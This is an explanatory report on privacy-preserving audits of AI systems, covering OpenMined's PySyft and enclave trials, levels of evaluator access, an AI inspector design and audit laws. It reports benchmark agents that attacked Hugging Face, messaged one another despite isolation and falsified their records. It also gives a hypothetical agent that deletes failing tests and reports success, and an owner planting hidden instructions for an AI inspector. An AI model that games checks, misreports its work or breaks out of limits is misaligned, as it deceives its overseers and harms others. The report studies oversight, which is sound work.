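Between 2022 and 2026, OpenMined took part in four trials that tested parts of the framework on working systems. In two, outside researchers sent queries to data that stayed on its owner's machines. The other two brought a model and a set of test questions together in an enclave, under joint approval. Participants wrote the accounts of all four trials, which describe the set-up in much more detail than the findings.

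### Recommendation algorithms and the Christchurch Call

In March 2019 a terrorist killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and streamed the attack live on Facebook for 17 minutes. New Zealand and France responded with the Christchurch Call, in which governments and internet companies promised to work against violent extremist material online. The companies also agreed to review whether their recommendation algorithms led people towards it. Letting outsiders study those algorithms was difficult to negotiate because the companies were concerned about users' privacy and their own trade secrets.

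In September 2022, New Zealand, the United States, Microsoft and Twitter announced that they would support OpenMined in building free tools for such studies. The tools were meant to let independent researchers affordably investigate the effects of algorithms across society and repeat one another's work. *OpenMined*, the nonprofit's own case study on the UK government's website, describes the results of the first stage, which ended on 11 November 2023. By then, OpenMined had installed PySyft, its remote-execution software, at the video site Dailymotion and at LinkedIn, which Microsoft owns, but not at Twitter. Four outside researchers had queried logs of how people used the platforms' recommendations, starting with one who collected descriptive statistics for the others to build on.

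Differential privacy, with a budget that the company set and PySyft enforced, protected individual users in the results. It did not protect business secrets, such as which kinds of post the algorithm favours overall. To protect those, the company had to rely on reading the researchers' code before running it. The researchers had to trust the company to load complete logs and run the code honestly.

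The project showed that two companies would answer statistical questions from four researchers, but the case study reports no finding on whether either algorithm promoted extremist material. At the time of writing, organisations also still needed OpenMined's help to use PySyft on private data. The case study therefore goes too far in concluding that privacy, security and intellectual property are "no longer legitimate barriers" to outside oversight of AI.

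### Searching a private training set

The next trial tested whether an outsider could search a language model's training data for dangerous knowledge without reading the data. EleutherAI, a nonprofit that researches language models, hosted a private dataset of more than 200,000 documents. Most were ordinary web text, but the dataset also included a non-public collection from the UK AI Safety Institute, a government body. This collection contained a lot of information on three biological agents, which served as fairly harmless substitutes for dangerous ones.

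The evaluator wrote a search for each agent's name, using a standard method that ranks documents by how often they contain a word and gives rare words more weight. EleutherAI ran the code, inspected the roughly 60 documents it flagged, and released a summary, so the evaluator never saw the documents.

| Search term | Share of documents returned | Precision (share of returned documents that were relevant) | Recall (share of relevant documents that the search found) |
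|---|---|---|---|
| "subtilis" (a soil bacterium) | 0.01% | 79% | 79% |
| "RSV" (a respiratory virus) | 0.03% | 11% | 60% |
| "influenza" | 0.03% | 21% | 57% |

The search worked well for "subtilis", probably because people write that name in fewer ways. Nearly nine in ten documents returned for "RSV" were irrelevant, and the influenza search missed 43% of relevant documents. EleutherAI considers missed documents the more serious problem, since a large model can learn from even a few loosely related documents.

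The partners could calculate these figures only because they knew in advance which documents were relevant. A real auditor would have no such list, and could not tell whether a search that found nothing meant the data was clean or the search was poor. EleutherAI therefore advises evaluators to measure how well their method works before they send it to an owner. It also suggests that owners could release small samples of documents to help explain odd results. This would reduce secrecy slightly but improve the audit.

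The evaluator could not confirm that EleutherAI had run the search as written or used the promised data. EleutherAI listed this verification as work still to do. It also inspected the results before releasing them, and a less cooperative owner could have used that step to withhold an embarrassing result.

### The 2024 rehearsal with GPT-2

An enclave can supply part of that missing proof. In 2024, OpenMined tried one with staff from Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute, using public substitutes for both sides' confidential material. GPT-2, which OpenAI had released in 2019, stood in for an Anthropic model, and five rows of CAMEL-bio, a public biology dataset, stood in for the institute's test questions.

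Each side ran its own server and changed its firewall rules to let the other parties connect. The enclave ran in Microsoft's Azure cloud on an AMD processor and an NVIDIA H100 GPU, whose protected mode was still in public beta. Microsoft and NVIDIA ran the services that checked the attestations. Only the researcher who had started the test received the result.

In *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, Trask and colleagues set out to study how two organisations agree on a computation, and they report no score for GPT-2. People spent about 96% of the 28-minute session writing and approving the test. The researcher could see the model's whole architecture, which would have been a serious leak with a commercial model. Participants also found that the process showed them too much technical detail. They asked for something like the padlock icon in a web browser, which shows that a connection is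 secure without listing the certificates behind it.

### The double-blind tests of Gemini

In August 2026, Google DeepMind announced two tests in which both sides had real secrets. Both tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, from the fastest and cheapest line of Google's Gemini models. AVERI ran the first test with unreleased prompts from MLCommons, an industry consortium that produces benchmarks. The Singapore AI Safety Institute ran the second with its own prompts. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, neither evaluator could see the weights, and Google DeepMind could see neither the prompts nor the answers.

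The participants' claim that this was a world first is fairly narrow. The test was new in that it combined one organisation's commercial language model with another's closed benchmark. In *Double Blind Evals*, the participants' joint technical paper, Trask and colleagues note that MLCommons' medical platform had already been used to test encrypted medical-imaging models in a Google enclave.

Google put an older model at risk rather than its newest. Its *Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite Model Card* (2025) dates from July 2025, and its *Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite Model Evaluation* (2026) appeared in March 2026, five months before the announcement. A leak of the older weights would still have been damaging, but less so than a leak of the latest ones.

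AVERI's test ran on a virtual machine in Google's cloud, with an Intel processor that encrypts its memory and one 80 GB H100 GPU. Google streamed the uncompressed weights into the enclave and ran them with its usual serving software. PySyft handled the submission and approval of each side's code.

The prompts came from the reserve set of AILuminate, a benchmark that measures how often a chatbot gives harmful answers. No model had ever processed them. They covered chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime. The people who wrote them worked under strict confidentiality terms, and MLCommons did not share the prompts widely even with the working groups that defined the hazards. Singapore's prompts were designed to draw out content that would be harmful in the Singaporean context.

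AVERI encrypted the prompts, decrypted the answers and had its own staff mark them. In the paper's general design, the enclave instead marks the answers and releases only overall figures. Human marking suits this kind of benchmark, but Google could not check the marking because it could not see the questions or the answers. The paper also does not describe a limit on how much the answers could reveal about the model.

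The joint paper and the announcements by Google DeepMind and OpenMined do not report Gemini's scores, the number of prompts it answered, or the length and cost of the tests. The paper gives the enclave's slowdown as less than 5%, but this figure comes from a 2023 NVIDIA article and was not measured during the trial.

Publishing a score need not have revealed much about Gemini. MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* explains that AILuminate normally grades systems on a five-point scale from "Poor" to "Excellent", so a published grade would carry less than three bits of information. A "Good" system gives between 0.5 and 1.5 times as many violating answers as a reference based on two open models, each with fewer than 15 billion weights. AVERI could run such models on its own machines, with the same prompts, to make the comparison.

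The clearest benefit was protecting the evaluators' prompts. If the enclave worked as intended, Google did not retain a copy, so the evaluators can reuse the prompts on a later Gemini model.

That benefit still requires an unusual degree of trust in Google. Collusion between the cloud provider and the chip maker is less of a concern when the provider has no stake in the result, as was arguably true of Microsoft in the GPT-2 rehearsal. In the Gemini tests, however, Google was both the cloud provider and the company being examined. It also verified the attestation and kept some of its code hidden from AVERI.

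Outsiders also can't fully verify the enclave's operating system. Nobody outside Google can rebuild a particular version and get an identical copy, because the build uses private signing keys. However, the source code is public, Google publishes the expected fingerprints, and outsiders have validated the build process. Trask and colleagues acknowledge these weaknesses and plan to return to them. They don't describe any check that the weights in the enclave were the ones Google's customers use.

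### The four trials compared

In the table below, "technical" means that software or hardware enforced the protection, and "trust" means that it rested on a contract or goodwill.

| Component | Christchurch Call | EleutherAI's dataset | GPT-2 rehearsal | Gemini tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input privacy | Technical for the logs; absent for the researchers' code | Technical for the documents; absent for the search code | Technical for both sides, except that the architecture was visible | Technical for both sides, with some trust in Google |
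| Output privacy | Technical for individual users; trust for business secrets | Trust: EleutherAI checked the results by hand | Technical control over who received the result; no limit on what it revealed | Technical control over who received the answers; no described limit on what they revealed |
| Input verification | Trust | Trust | Not tested, since both inputs were public | Trust that the weights and prompts were the stated ones |
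| Output verification | Trust: the company ran the code | Trust: EleutherAI ran the code | Technical, through attestation | Partly technical; trust for Google's hidden code and AVERI's marking |
| Flow governance | Technical enforcement of the privacy budget, but the company set it | Absent for the evaluator: EleutherAI approved both code and results | Technical: both sides had to approve | Technical: both sides had to approve |

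The audits were weakest on input verification. None of the accounts describes a cryptographic commitment tying the data or model under test to the one in everyday use. An owner could therefore have prepared a cleaner log, dataset or model for any of these audits, and the evaluator would have had no technical way to notice. For the Gemini tests, Google could have published a commitment to the production weights beforehand and let the enclave check that the tested model matched it.

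### Staff time, approvals and scale

After the Gemini tests, Trask and colleagues named legal agreements and code review as the main bottleneck, ahead of computing overhead, but did not say how many days or staff these took. The 2024 team had proposed to measure how long each organisation took to gather its approvals, but it gave no figure either.

The trials' dates give a rough idea of how long an audit takes. The first stage of the Christchurch Call project ended about 14 months after the announcement, and the three searches of EleutherAI's dataset came out of several months of collaboration. About two years passed between the GPT-2 rehearsal and the Gemini tests. These periods include building the software, so a repeat audit should be quicker. Singapore's test came after AVERI's and used the same model, so it could have shown how much quicker, but the joint paper does not compare the two.

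OpenMined was involved in every trial, so the trials do not show that two organisations could run an audit without its help. OpenMined describes practical problems that are largely missing from academic work on privacy technology, such as how to connect without opening new holes in a firewall, or what happens when partners update their software at different times. Grants have paid for much of the work on these problems. Coefficient Giving, a grant-maker, has supported it for several years, and earlier funders included Google, Microsoft, Twitter and Meta. The cost of a single audit would therefore understate the spending that made the trials possible.

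Size is a further obstacle. The Gemini test ran on one GPU, but a model with a trillion weights, stored at 8 bits each, would take up 1,000 GB and need at least 13 GPUs of that kind. Trask and colleagues name protected clusters as their next step. The 2024 team warned that connecting many GPUs also creates new leaks, because the timing of messages between them can reveal details of the model.

Human review of results will not scale easily either. EleutherAI could read 60 documents, but if a search flagged 0.03% of a billion-document dataset, the owner would have to inspect 300,000 before releasing anything.

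### Unwelcome findings

None of these accounts includes a result that an owner would have wanted to hide. This is unsurprising for most of the trials. The Christchurch Call researchers began with descriptive statistics, and the GPT-2 rehearsal contained nothing secret. EleutherAI's partners searched for the agents that the institute's documents covered, so they were almost certain to find something.

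The Gemini tests differed in using prompts designed to provoke harmful answers. AVERI and the Singapore institute may well have found some, but the joint paper does not report whether they did. The trial therefore shows that Google would let outsiders test its model with such prompts in private, but not whether it would accept publication of a bad result. A stricter trial could settle this by having the model's owner agree beforehand that the evaluator will publish the score, whatever it is. Someone could also plant a flaw in the model without telling the evaluator, to see whether an audit under these restrictions finds it.

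### The agreement between NIST and OpenMined

In March 2026 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the standards agency NIST, signed a research and development agreement with OpenMined. According to NIST's *Announcement* (2026), the two will use PySyft and its successors for evaluations in which the data, the model or the benchmark has to stay confidential. The center is particularly interested in tests that reflect real-world use, such as measuring whether AI makes workers more productive. These would need workplace records, which are harder to share than a set of prompts.

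NIST expects the work to inform voluntary standards, best practices and recommendations for organisations that build or adopt AI. The announcement includes no deadline and no names of participating companies or models.

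## Fixed questions and open-ended investigation

The trial audits mostly ran searches and test questions written beforehand. This suggests an objection to structured transparency as a whole. Privacy tools limit an audit to questions the parties agreed on in advance, but investigators often find serious faults by following unexpected clues. Audits that protect secrets may therefore miss the faults that matter most.

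### What the parties have to fix in advance

A zero-knowledge proof needs an exact claim, and the enclaves in OpenMined's trials ran only code that both sides had approved. But the evaluator doesn't have to write every question beforehand. A proof of inference fixes the model but not the prompt, and an enclave that hides the prompts can let the evaluator read one answer before writing the next prompt. In both cases, the parties fix the kind of computation and the form of the result in advance.

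That restriction is mild for an evaluator who only wants to send prompts but severe for one who wants to study the weights or the training records, because nobody can list all the useful calculations in advance, and an unrestricted calculation could output the weights. How strong the objection is therefore depends on how much an evaluator can learn through prompts alone.

### What deeper access adds

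Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, argue that prompts reveal too little. They distinguish several kinds of access:

| Access | What the evaluator can do | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Send prompts and read the answers | Benchmarks and attempts to provoke harmful answers |
| Grey-box | Also see some internal values, such as the probabilities of words | More efficient searches for failures |
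| De facto white-box | Run any analysis on the model's internals, without being able to copy the weights | Study of how the model reaches its answers, and fine-tuning |
| White-box | See, copy and change the weights | The same tests, without relying on the owner's system |
| Outside-the-box | Read code, training data, documents and the company's own test results, and get help from its staff | Checks on how the company built the model, and clues about where to look |

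Testing a model with prompts can reveal a fault but can't rule one out, because there are too many possible inputs to test. Casper and colleagues give the example of a model that panders to its users' politics. An evaluator with black-box access can only look for pandering in the model's answers. An evaluator who can read the model's internal activations can also test whether they differ between conservative and liberal users. If a program can't use those activations to tell the two groups apart, that is much stronger evidence than the answers alone that the model treats them alike.

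Access to the weights also lets an evaluator fine-tune the model, which shows whether safety training removed an ability or only hid it. A hidden ability matters if the weights leak or the company lets customers fine-tune the model. Outside-the-box material helps the evaluator decide what to examine. For example, an evaluator who knows what the company has already tested can concentrate on the rest. Casper and colleagues also cite researchers who examined widely used training datasets and found hateful and sexual content, including child abuse material, that others had overlooked.

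Some of this case rests on methods that are still developing. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that tools for interpreting a model's internals are imperfect, and that some black-box methods are competitive on language models. In January 2024 they knew of no outside audit of a leading model that had gone much beyond black-box access, so they could not compare the results of shallow and deep audits. Google, by contrast, told EU lawmakers in 2021 that there would always be better methods than access to source code, such as auditing inputs and outputs.

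De facto white-box access is the natural aim for structured transparency because the weights stay with the owner. But this alone does not protect them. Casper and colleagues point out that leaking a few weights would probably do little harm, but an evaluator might be able to reconstruct the model from the products of weights and the values they are multiplied by.

### Investigations inside AI companies in 2026

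Evaluators have since been allowed to do more than prompt models. In 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test internal models, read their chains of thought (the models' written reasoning) and review unpublished evidence about the risk of AI agents causing harm inside the companies. METR wrote a private report for each company and one public report. The companies decided which unpublished evidence the public report could include but had no editorial control over the report.

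In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running on a hacking benchmark attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The attack led to a closer inspection at OpenAI's offices by two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. In about 7% of the roughly 1,300 transcripts, agents had falsified small parts of their own records.

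Reading the agents' reasoning also changed the explanation for their actions. The Decoder, which covered Hugging Face's forensic analysis of some 17,600 automated actions, reported that the agents' goal was to steal test solutions. METR concluded that they mainly wanted to learn how the benchmark's automatic scorer worked, a motive that guarding the solutions better would not have removed.

The investigators worked from seven questions that they had agreed with OpenAI on 29 July, such as how the agents reasoned and whether they concealed their actions. Six of the seven closely resembled questions that METR had published for such investigations a day earlier. Fixing the questions did not prevent discoveries, because they were broad and the investigators could read the evidence themselves.

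The choice of evidence mattered more. OpenAI planned a two-day visit and supplied about 285 transcripts, which it had found by searching for known signs of intrusion. The investigators reported gaps, and OpenAI invited them back twice. By the last visit, it had added 1,196 transcripts, chosen because the agents in them had used the main message board. METR expanded and revised its report after each return visit. On the third visit, for example, the investigators learned that a term they had taken for a stage of a project was an agent's name.

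This is good evidence that a search for known signs gives an incomplete picture, but it is only one case, and nobody tried to answer the same questions with privacy tools for comparison. The investigators also could not run the model behind about 95% of the activity. OpenAI said it had closed that model to its own researchers too. The agreement excluded questions about how the behaviour arose in training and whether OpenAI's safeguards were effective.

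OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, and it limited direct quotations of raw reasoning to 30 passages. METR says that, except where the report notes it, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions. But METR also acknowledges that it did not want to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this affected some of its drafting decisions.

### One investigation, run twice

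Suppose a company has a log of 10,000 runs in which an AI agent repaired software. In 65 of them, unknown to the evaluator, the agent deleted a test it could not pass and reported success.

In one version of the audit, the evaluator and the owner agree on ten questions beforehand. Nine are about known dangers, such as reading passwords or sending data outside the company. The tenth is how often the agent reported success after failing its final tests. All ten answers are zero, but the tenth is zero only because the agent removed some of the tests and passed the rest.

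In the other version, the evaluator starts with that last question and follows up. The evaluator also knows that 200 of the tasks contained mistakes that made them impossible.

| Question | Answer | What the evaluator concludes |
|---|---|---|
| How often did the agent report success after failing its final tests? | 0 | Nothing is obviously wrong |
| How many of the 200 impossible tasks did it report as solved? | 40 | Something is wrong |
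| In how many of those 40 did it use the internet? | 0 | Dead end |
| In how many did it open another task's files? | 0 | Dead end |
| In how many did it delete a test? | 40 | This is how it "solved" them |
| In how many of the other 9,800 runs did it delete a test it could not pass and report success? | 25 | The fault also affects ordinary tasks |

The evaluator then asks to read five of the 65 transcripts to see whether the agent deleted the tests by mistake or to cheat.

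| | Fixed list | Follow-up questions |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 10 | 6, including 2 dead ends |
| Approvals needed | 1 | 7, including one for the transcripts |
| Numbers released | 10 | 6 |
| Transcripts released | 0 | 5 |
| Faulty runs found | 0 | 65 |

The follow-up version involved fewer questions but disclosed far more. Ten counts carry at most about 133 bits, while five transcripts of 10,000 tokens each could carry up to 850,000 bits. The evaluator had found all 65 runs before opening a transcript, so most of the disclosure came from explaining the fault.

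The fixed list missed the fault only because nobody had thought to ask about deleted tests. Once an investigation has found the fault, evaluators can add that question to every later list, including those for other companies. Open-ended investigation is therefore most valuable for finding new kinds of fault, and a few such investigations could improve many routine audits.

### Why follow-up questions are harder to protect

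An owner can review a fixed list of questions all at once. In an open-ended investigation, follow-up questions depend on earlier answers, so the owner has to approve them one at a time or accept a general rule about what the evaluator may ask. Approving each question separately is slow and gives the owner repeated chances to veto.

Questions that lead to no finding also use up the query budget. With a budget of five questions, the evaluator in the example would have found the 40 false successes on impossible tasks but not the 25 on ordinary tasks.

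The questions also reveal what the evaluator suspects. An owner who can read them knows by the fifth that the evaluator is looking at deleted tests. If the owner had to commit to the log before the audit, it could not change the records afterward. But it could still train its next model not to delete tests, and the model might find another way to cheat.

Hiding the questions in an enclave would avoid this, but a program would then have to enforce the agreed limits. Rejecting a request for more than a count would be easy, but it would be much harder to detect whether a series of innocent-looking counts was exposing a trade secret.

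### Staged access, mock data and secure rooms

The parties could start with narrow access and agree on what would widen it. In the example, a rule might let the evaluator read any run in which the agent reported solving an impossible task, which would open only 40 of the 10,000 transcripts. The rule works only if the early stage can reveal a reason for suspicion, and the fixed list in the example revealed none. METR's access also widened, but by invitation, and a less cooperative company could have stopped after two days. Casper and colleagues suggest letting a developer object to a particular request and have someone adjudicate the objection. The adjudicator could also rule on an evaluator's request for more access.

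Exploring mock data, as evaluators do in PySyft, places almost no burden on the owner and prevents dead ends caused by badly written code. But a mock log contains only the faults its maker put there, so the evaluator in the example would not have seen a deleted test. A mock model may be more useful if it is a smaller version of the real one, since the two may share some faults.

Secure rooms allow much freer investigation. The evaluators visit the owner's premises, work on the real material and leave without copies. Casper and colleagues compare this with the International Atomic Energy Agency, which employs more than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries to visit nuclear sites. Financial auditing adds confidentiality training, contracts that define the engagement and laws against conflicts of interest. Casper and colleagues suggest that employees may pose a greater risk of leaks than auditors,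 because they already see the company's secrets and rivals regularly try to hire them. They also note that a company may have less influence over visiting auditors than over employees, whose careers depend on it.

A secure room relies mainly on trust in the visitors, who will remember what they read. Visits are also expensive. The investigation at OpenAI took three people six days and used about $400,000 worth of computing credits, which OpenAI provided free.

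### An AI inspector that answers only yes or no

An AI inspector could read everything and then forget it. Rowstron (2026), in *Agentic Witnessing*, describes such a system, developed at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a British public research funder. It works as follows:

1. The owner's system hashes every file and gives the list of hashes to the inspector, an AI agent in a secure enclave. If a file changes during the audit, the inspector stops.
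2. The evaluator's own AI agent breaks a broad question, such as whether some code does what a paper describes, into simple ones.
3. For each simple question, the inspector lists, searches and reads the owner's files until it reaches an answer.
4. A filter lets out only "true", "false", "unsure" or "error".
5. The evaluator's agent uses that answer to choose its next question, and finally writes a verdict.
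6. The owner's system and the inspector both sign a running record of the audit. The inspector's reasoning goes into an encrypted report that only the owner can open.

Rowstron suggests limits of 40 questions per session and 50 file requests per question. The system fixes the form of the answers but lets the evaluator follow clues, contrary to the objection that privacy tools could not allow this.

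Rowstron tested it on the published code of 21 computer science projects, treating the code as secret. The evaluator's agent had each project's paper and five broad questions. In a control run, the agent had the wrong paper. Rowstron also gave the code, the paper and the verdicts to Gemini CLI, a Google coding tool, and asked it to answer the questions and then compare its answers with the verdicts.

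| Broad question | Verdicts with the right paper | Disputed by Gemini CLI | With the wrong paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the code implement the paper? | 18 yes, 2 partly, 1 no | 0 | All no, correctly |
| Is there good evidence that the code produced the paper's results? | 19 yes, 2 no | 0 | All no, correctly |
| Is the code complete and tested? | 17 yes, 4 no | 5 | 6 verdicts changed |
| Is it of production or prototype quality? | 5 production, 16 prototype | 2 | 4 changed |
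| Does it implement cryptography correctly? | 5 yes, 14 no, 2 not applicable | 4 | 8 changed |

The system did very well at matching code to papers. It also found an unexpected fault in Rowstron's own project: the code did not yet include the limits on questions described in a draft of the paper.

The system was less reliable on the other three questions. Gemini CLI disputed 11 of those 63 verdicts, sometimes only for their reasoning. In the control run, 18 of the 63 changed even though the code was the same. Rowstron says these were mostly borderline cases. The system clearly failed on a project called StreamBox, which it judged complete and of prototype quality. According to Gemini CLI, the project's source files were empty skeletons.

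The audits lasted between 20 and 85 minutes and used an average of 38 simple questions each. Seven used more than 40, so a limit of 40 questions for the whole audit would have cut them short.

These results probably overstate how well the system would work on real secrets. The code was public, so the model may have seen some of it in training. Rowstron did not check every statement by hand, and the inspector and the comparison tool both used Gemini models, so they could have made the same mistakes. The test computer had no suitable enclave, so Rowstron simulated one. The inspector sent what it read to Google's Gemini 3 Pro over the internet, which would have exposed a real owner's files to another company. A small model could run inside the enclave, but Rowstron expects it to reason less well. Confidential services for the most advanced models, such as the one OpenAI is testing, could solve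 this problem.

### Who checks the inspector

An owner could hide instructions in its files telling the inspector to report that all is well. Rowstron accepts that the system cannot reliably prevent this and relies on deterrence. The owner must plant the instructions before the audit starts, and the signed record will show that the inspector read them. However, the evaluator cannot open the detailed record without the owner's help, so deterrence requires a contract or a court that can force the owner to open it.

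An inspector can also be wrong without anyone deceiving it. At OpenAI, METR had to rely heavily on AI agents because nobody could have read all the transcripts in the time available. The agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. One missed a large amount of data, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. METR's agents often adopted the viewpoint of the agents they were examining, and one summary did not make clear that an action was malicious and deceptive. The model doing the analysis, GPT-5.6 Sol, had also taken part in the attack. METR found no case of the model lying but was not confident that it would have noticed one.

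The investigators caught some of these errors by checking the analysis against the original transcripts. An evaluator who receives only yes or no from an enclave cannot do that. Evaluators could partly make up for it in three ways:

- They could plant known faults in test files and measure how many the inspector finds.
- They could put the same question to inspectors built on models from different companies, preferably excluding the company under investigation.
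- They could let a trusted person read a random sample of the evidence and the inspector's reasoning in a secure room.

The last check would again let a human see the secrets, but only a small part of them. For now, an AI inspector is better suited to deciding which files deserve a closer look than to clearing a company of serious wrongdoing.

### Claims that need outside judgement

Some claims depend on an outside judgement or experiment, so they cannot be checked by calculation alone. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* proves that no method lets a checker verify every such claim without learning the secret behind it, even if the checker has much more time than the original computation took.

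Suppose a company's AI system has designed a drug molecule. The company tells a possible partner that the molecule passes a series of laboratory tests, but wants to keep the structure secret. Anyone who wants a test result has to submit the structure to the laboratory.

The proof uses an idealised version with *m* tests and 2<sup>*m*</sup> possible molecules, in which every result is an independent coin flip. With 20 tests there are about a million molecules, and each has about a one in a million chance of passing every test. About 37% of the time, no molecule passes all 20.

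Suppose none does. A dishonest company picks a molecule at random, pretends that it passed every test, and otherwise behaves exactly as an honest company with a successful molecule would. The partner gets the same messages from both companies, and the laboratory's answers differ only for that molecule. The partner can therefore detect the lie only by asking the laboratory about that molecule, which requires knowing its structure. So any method that reliably catches a dishonest company must also reveal the structure when the company is honest.

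Debate, in which a second AI system argues against the first before a judge, does not avoid the problem. If both systems know the secret, a dishonest one can reveal it. If only one knows it, its opponent and the judge together are in the same position as the partner.

The theorem leaves room for private checks of particular claims, and real laboratory results are less random than coin flips. The paper also proposes a general remedy in which the laboratory signs each result together with the structure it tested. The company keeps the signed results and gives the partner a zero-knowledge proof that it holds a molecule with a valid signature for every passing result. The partner can check the proof quickly without contacting the laboratory. But the laboratory sees the structure, and the partner has to trust the laboratory to sign only genuine results and protect its signing key. If the outside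 judge is an AI model, an enclave can run it and sign its answers.

Signed answers can also support follow-up questions if an agreed program chooses them. The proof then shows that each question followed from the answers before it. A human investigator's hunches don't come from such a program. The investigator could sign each decision about what to ask next, but would have to see the evidence first.

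## Use in audit proposals and laws

The trial audits each examined a model or a body of data, but recent proposals and laws are mostly about auditing companies. A company's auditor has to find out which models exist, what each one can do, who approved their release and whether staff follow the safety rules. Structured transparency suits some of these tasks much better than others.

### Auditing a company instead of a model

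*Frontier AI Auditing*, a January 2026 paper, sets out a detailed plan for such audits. Its lead author, Miles Brundage, works at AVERI, which later ran one of the Gemini tests. Independent experts would use non-public information to check a company's safety and security claims and judge its practices against relevant standards. The audits would cover deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by AI systems, theft of models or data, and social harms such as addiction to AI.

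The paper argues for auditing whole companies because a correct finding about one part can mislead people about the rest. It calls this an abstraction error and describes four forms:

- **Portfolio blindness.** The auditor tests the best-known or best-behaved model, while the company uses a riskier one internally.
- **Configuration drift.** The company changes a filter, a tool or the system prompt after the audit.
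- **Unsafe combinations.** A model that refuses harmful requests in a chat may still do harm as part of an agent that chains many tools together.
- **Mismatched security.** The public API is secure, but the servers that store the weights are not. A thief could then run the model without its safeguards.

A commitment to the full set-up would expose configuration drift, but not models the company hasn't mentioned. To find those, auditors would also examine the company's computing hardware and decision-making.

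Compute accounting is one way to look for hidden models by comparing the computing power a company has with the uses it reports. Suppose a company has 10,000 GPUs, which can supply 7.2 million GPU-hours in a 30-day month. Its records account for 6.9 million GPU-hours, including idle time. An undisclosed training run that month could therefore have used at most 300,000 GPU-hours.

An enclave could do this sum without revealing the purpose of each run. But someone still has to confirm that the company doesn't own another 2,000 GPUs, which would add 1.44 million hours. That might take purchase records, a site visit or a tip-off from an employee. The paper recommends rewards for whistleblowers as well as technical checks.

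### Four levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how far outsiders can rely on an audit. Each level includes all the access given at the levels below it. The paper describes its cost estimates as very uncertain.

| Level | Length and cost | Main access | What it could still miss | Ready by (January 2026 estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
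| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | API access to several versions of a model, with safety filters on or off; some internal documents | Any deliberate concealment | Already possible |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Some internal values of the models; samples of training logs; computing records; interviews with staff | Hidden training runs and sophisticated fraud | Early to mid-2026, with investment |
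| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | Full access to all models, and authority to examine any part of the company | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident logs across all systems, several independent teams and unannounced inspections | Entirely new methods of evasion | Possibly late 2027 |

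The paper recommends AAL-1 as a minimum for all developers of advanced AI, and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. Auditors take most of the company's statements on trust at AAL-1, while at AAL-2 they would repeat some of the company's tests and check that the models they examined are the ones customers use. None of the trial audits described such a check.

All four levels require protecting secrets, and the paper starts with familiar methods. Auditors can sign nondisclosure agreements, work at the company's offices or use laptops that the company monitors. Firms planning a merger use "clean teams", whose members see confidential material but stay out of decisions where knowing it could create a conflict of interest. Several auditors could also divide the secrets among themselves so that none sees everything.

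Technical tools matter most at the two highest levels, where auditors need continuous access and can't assume that the company is honest. A data diode, which lets data travel in only one direction, could send out a small, agreed signal that a data centre was still running an audited model and not training a new one. Nobody could use it to send commands back in. Zero-knowledge proofs could establish other facts, provided the two sides specify the data and the calculation beforehand.

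In January 2026, *Frontier AI Auditing* said that confidential tests in enclaves needed "significant efficiency improvements" before they would suit the most advanced models. The Gemini tests in August gave reason to doubt this for small commercial models, but no trial audit has yet used a model too large for one GPU.

### Removing the excuse for refusing access

In a 2025 article, Beers and Toner, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, make the policy case for these tools, arguing that model owners can no longer treat privacy, security and intellectual property as "conclusive excuses" for keeping researchers out. They cite the Dailymotion trial, in which researchers found that the site's algorithm did not disproportionately promote highly suggestive videos. Because the researchers never saw the underlying data, the company could skip an extensive legal review.

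That saving may not apply to commercial AI models, since legal agreements and code review were the main bottleneck in the Gemini tests. Beers and Toner thought in 2025 that the basic research problems were solved and only engineering remained. Their view was reasonable for running a fixed test in an enclave, but not for the wider investigations that AAL-3 requires.

They also argue that keeping test questions secret lets an auditor reuse them for other clients, which makes it easier to run auditing as a private business.

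Beers and Toner recognise that technology cannot make an unwilling company cooperate; in OpenMined's trials, the model's owner could refuse any question. They recommend a legal safe harbour, which would protect auditors from lawsuits and account suspensions, and laws that require companies to accept important research. Their example is the proposed US Platform Accountability and Transparency Act, under which the National Science Foundation would vet research projects and social media companies would have to give approved researchers internal information. A public body would then decide which questions should be answered, and privacy tools would limit what else the researchers learned.

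*Frontier AI Auditing* suggests that if a company refuses access without a good reason, the auditor should draw a negative conclusion and report it, as financial auditors do. This remedy needs no new law, but it works only if customers, insurers or investors care about the auditor's opinion.

### What the laws require

Three states have passed laws on the most advanced AI models, but only Illinois requires outside audits. The White House Accord also includes audits, but its commitments are voluntary.

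| Measure | Legal force | Outside audit | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Law | No | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Law | No | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Law | Yes, every year | Audits start in 2028 |
| White House Accord | Voluntary | Yes, but with no date for finishing | Companies are to hire auditors by 31 December 2026 |

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, uses its title phrase to describe California's approach. Companies design their own methods of managing risk and publish the evidence for them, and government bodies have powers to check their claims. SB 53 requires a large developer to explain in its published safety framework how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks, but the law doesn't give those third parties a right to see anything.

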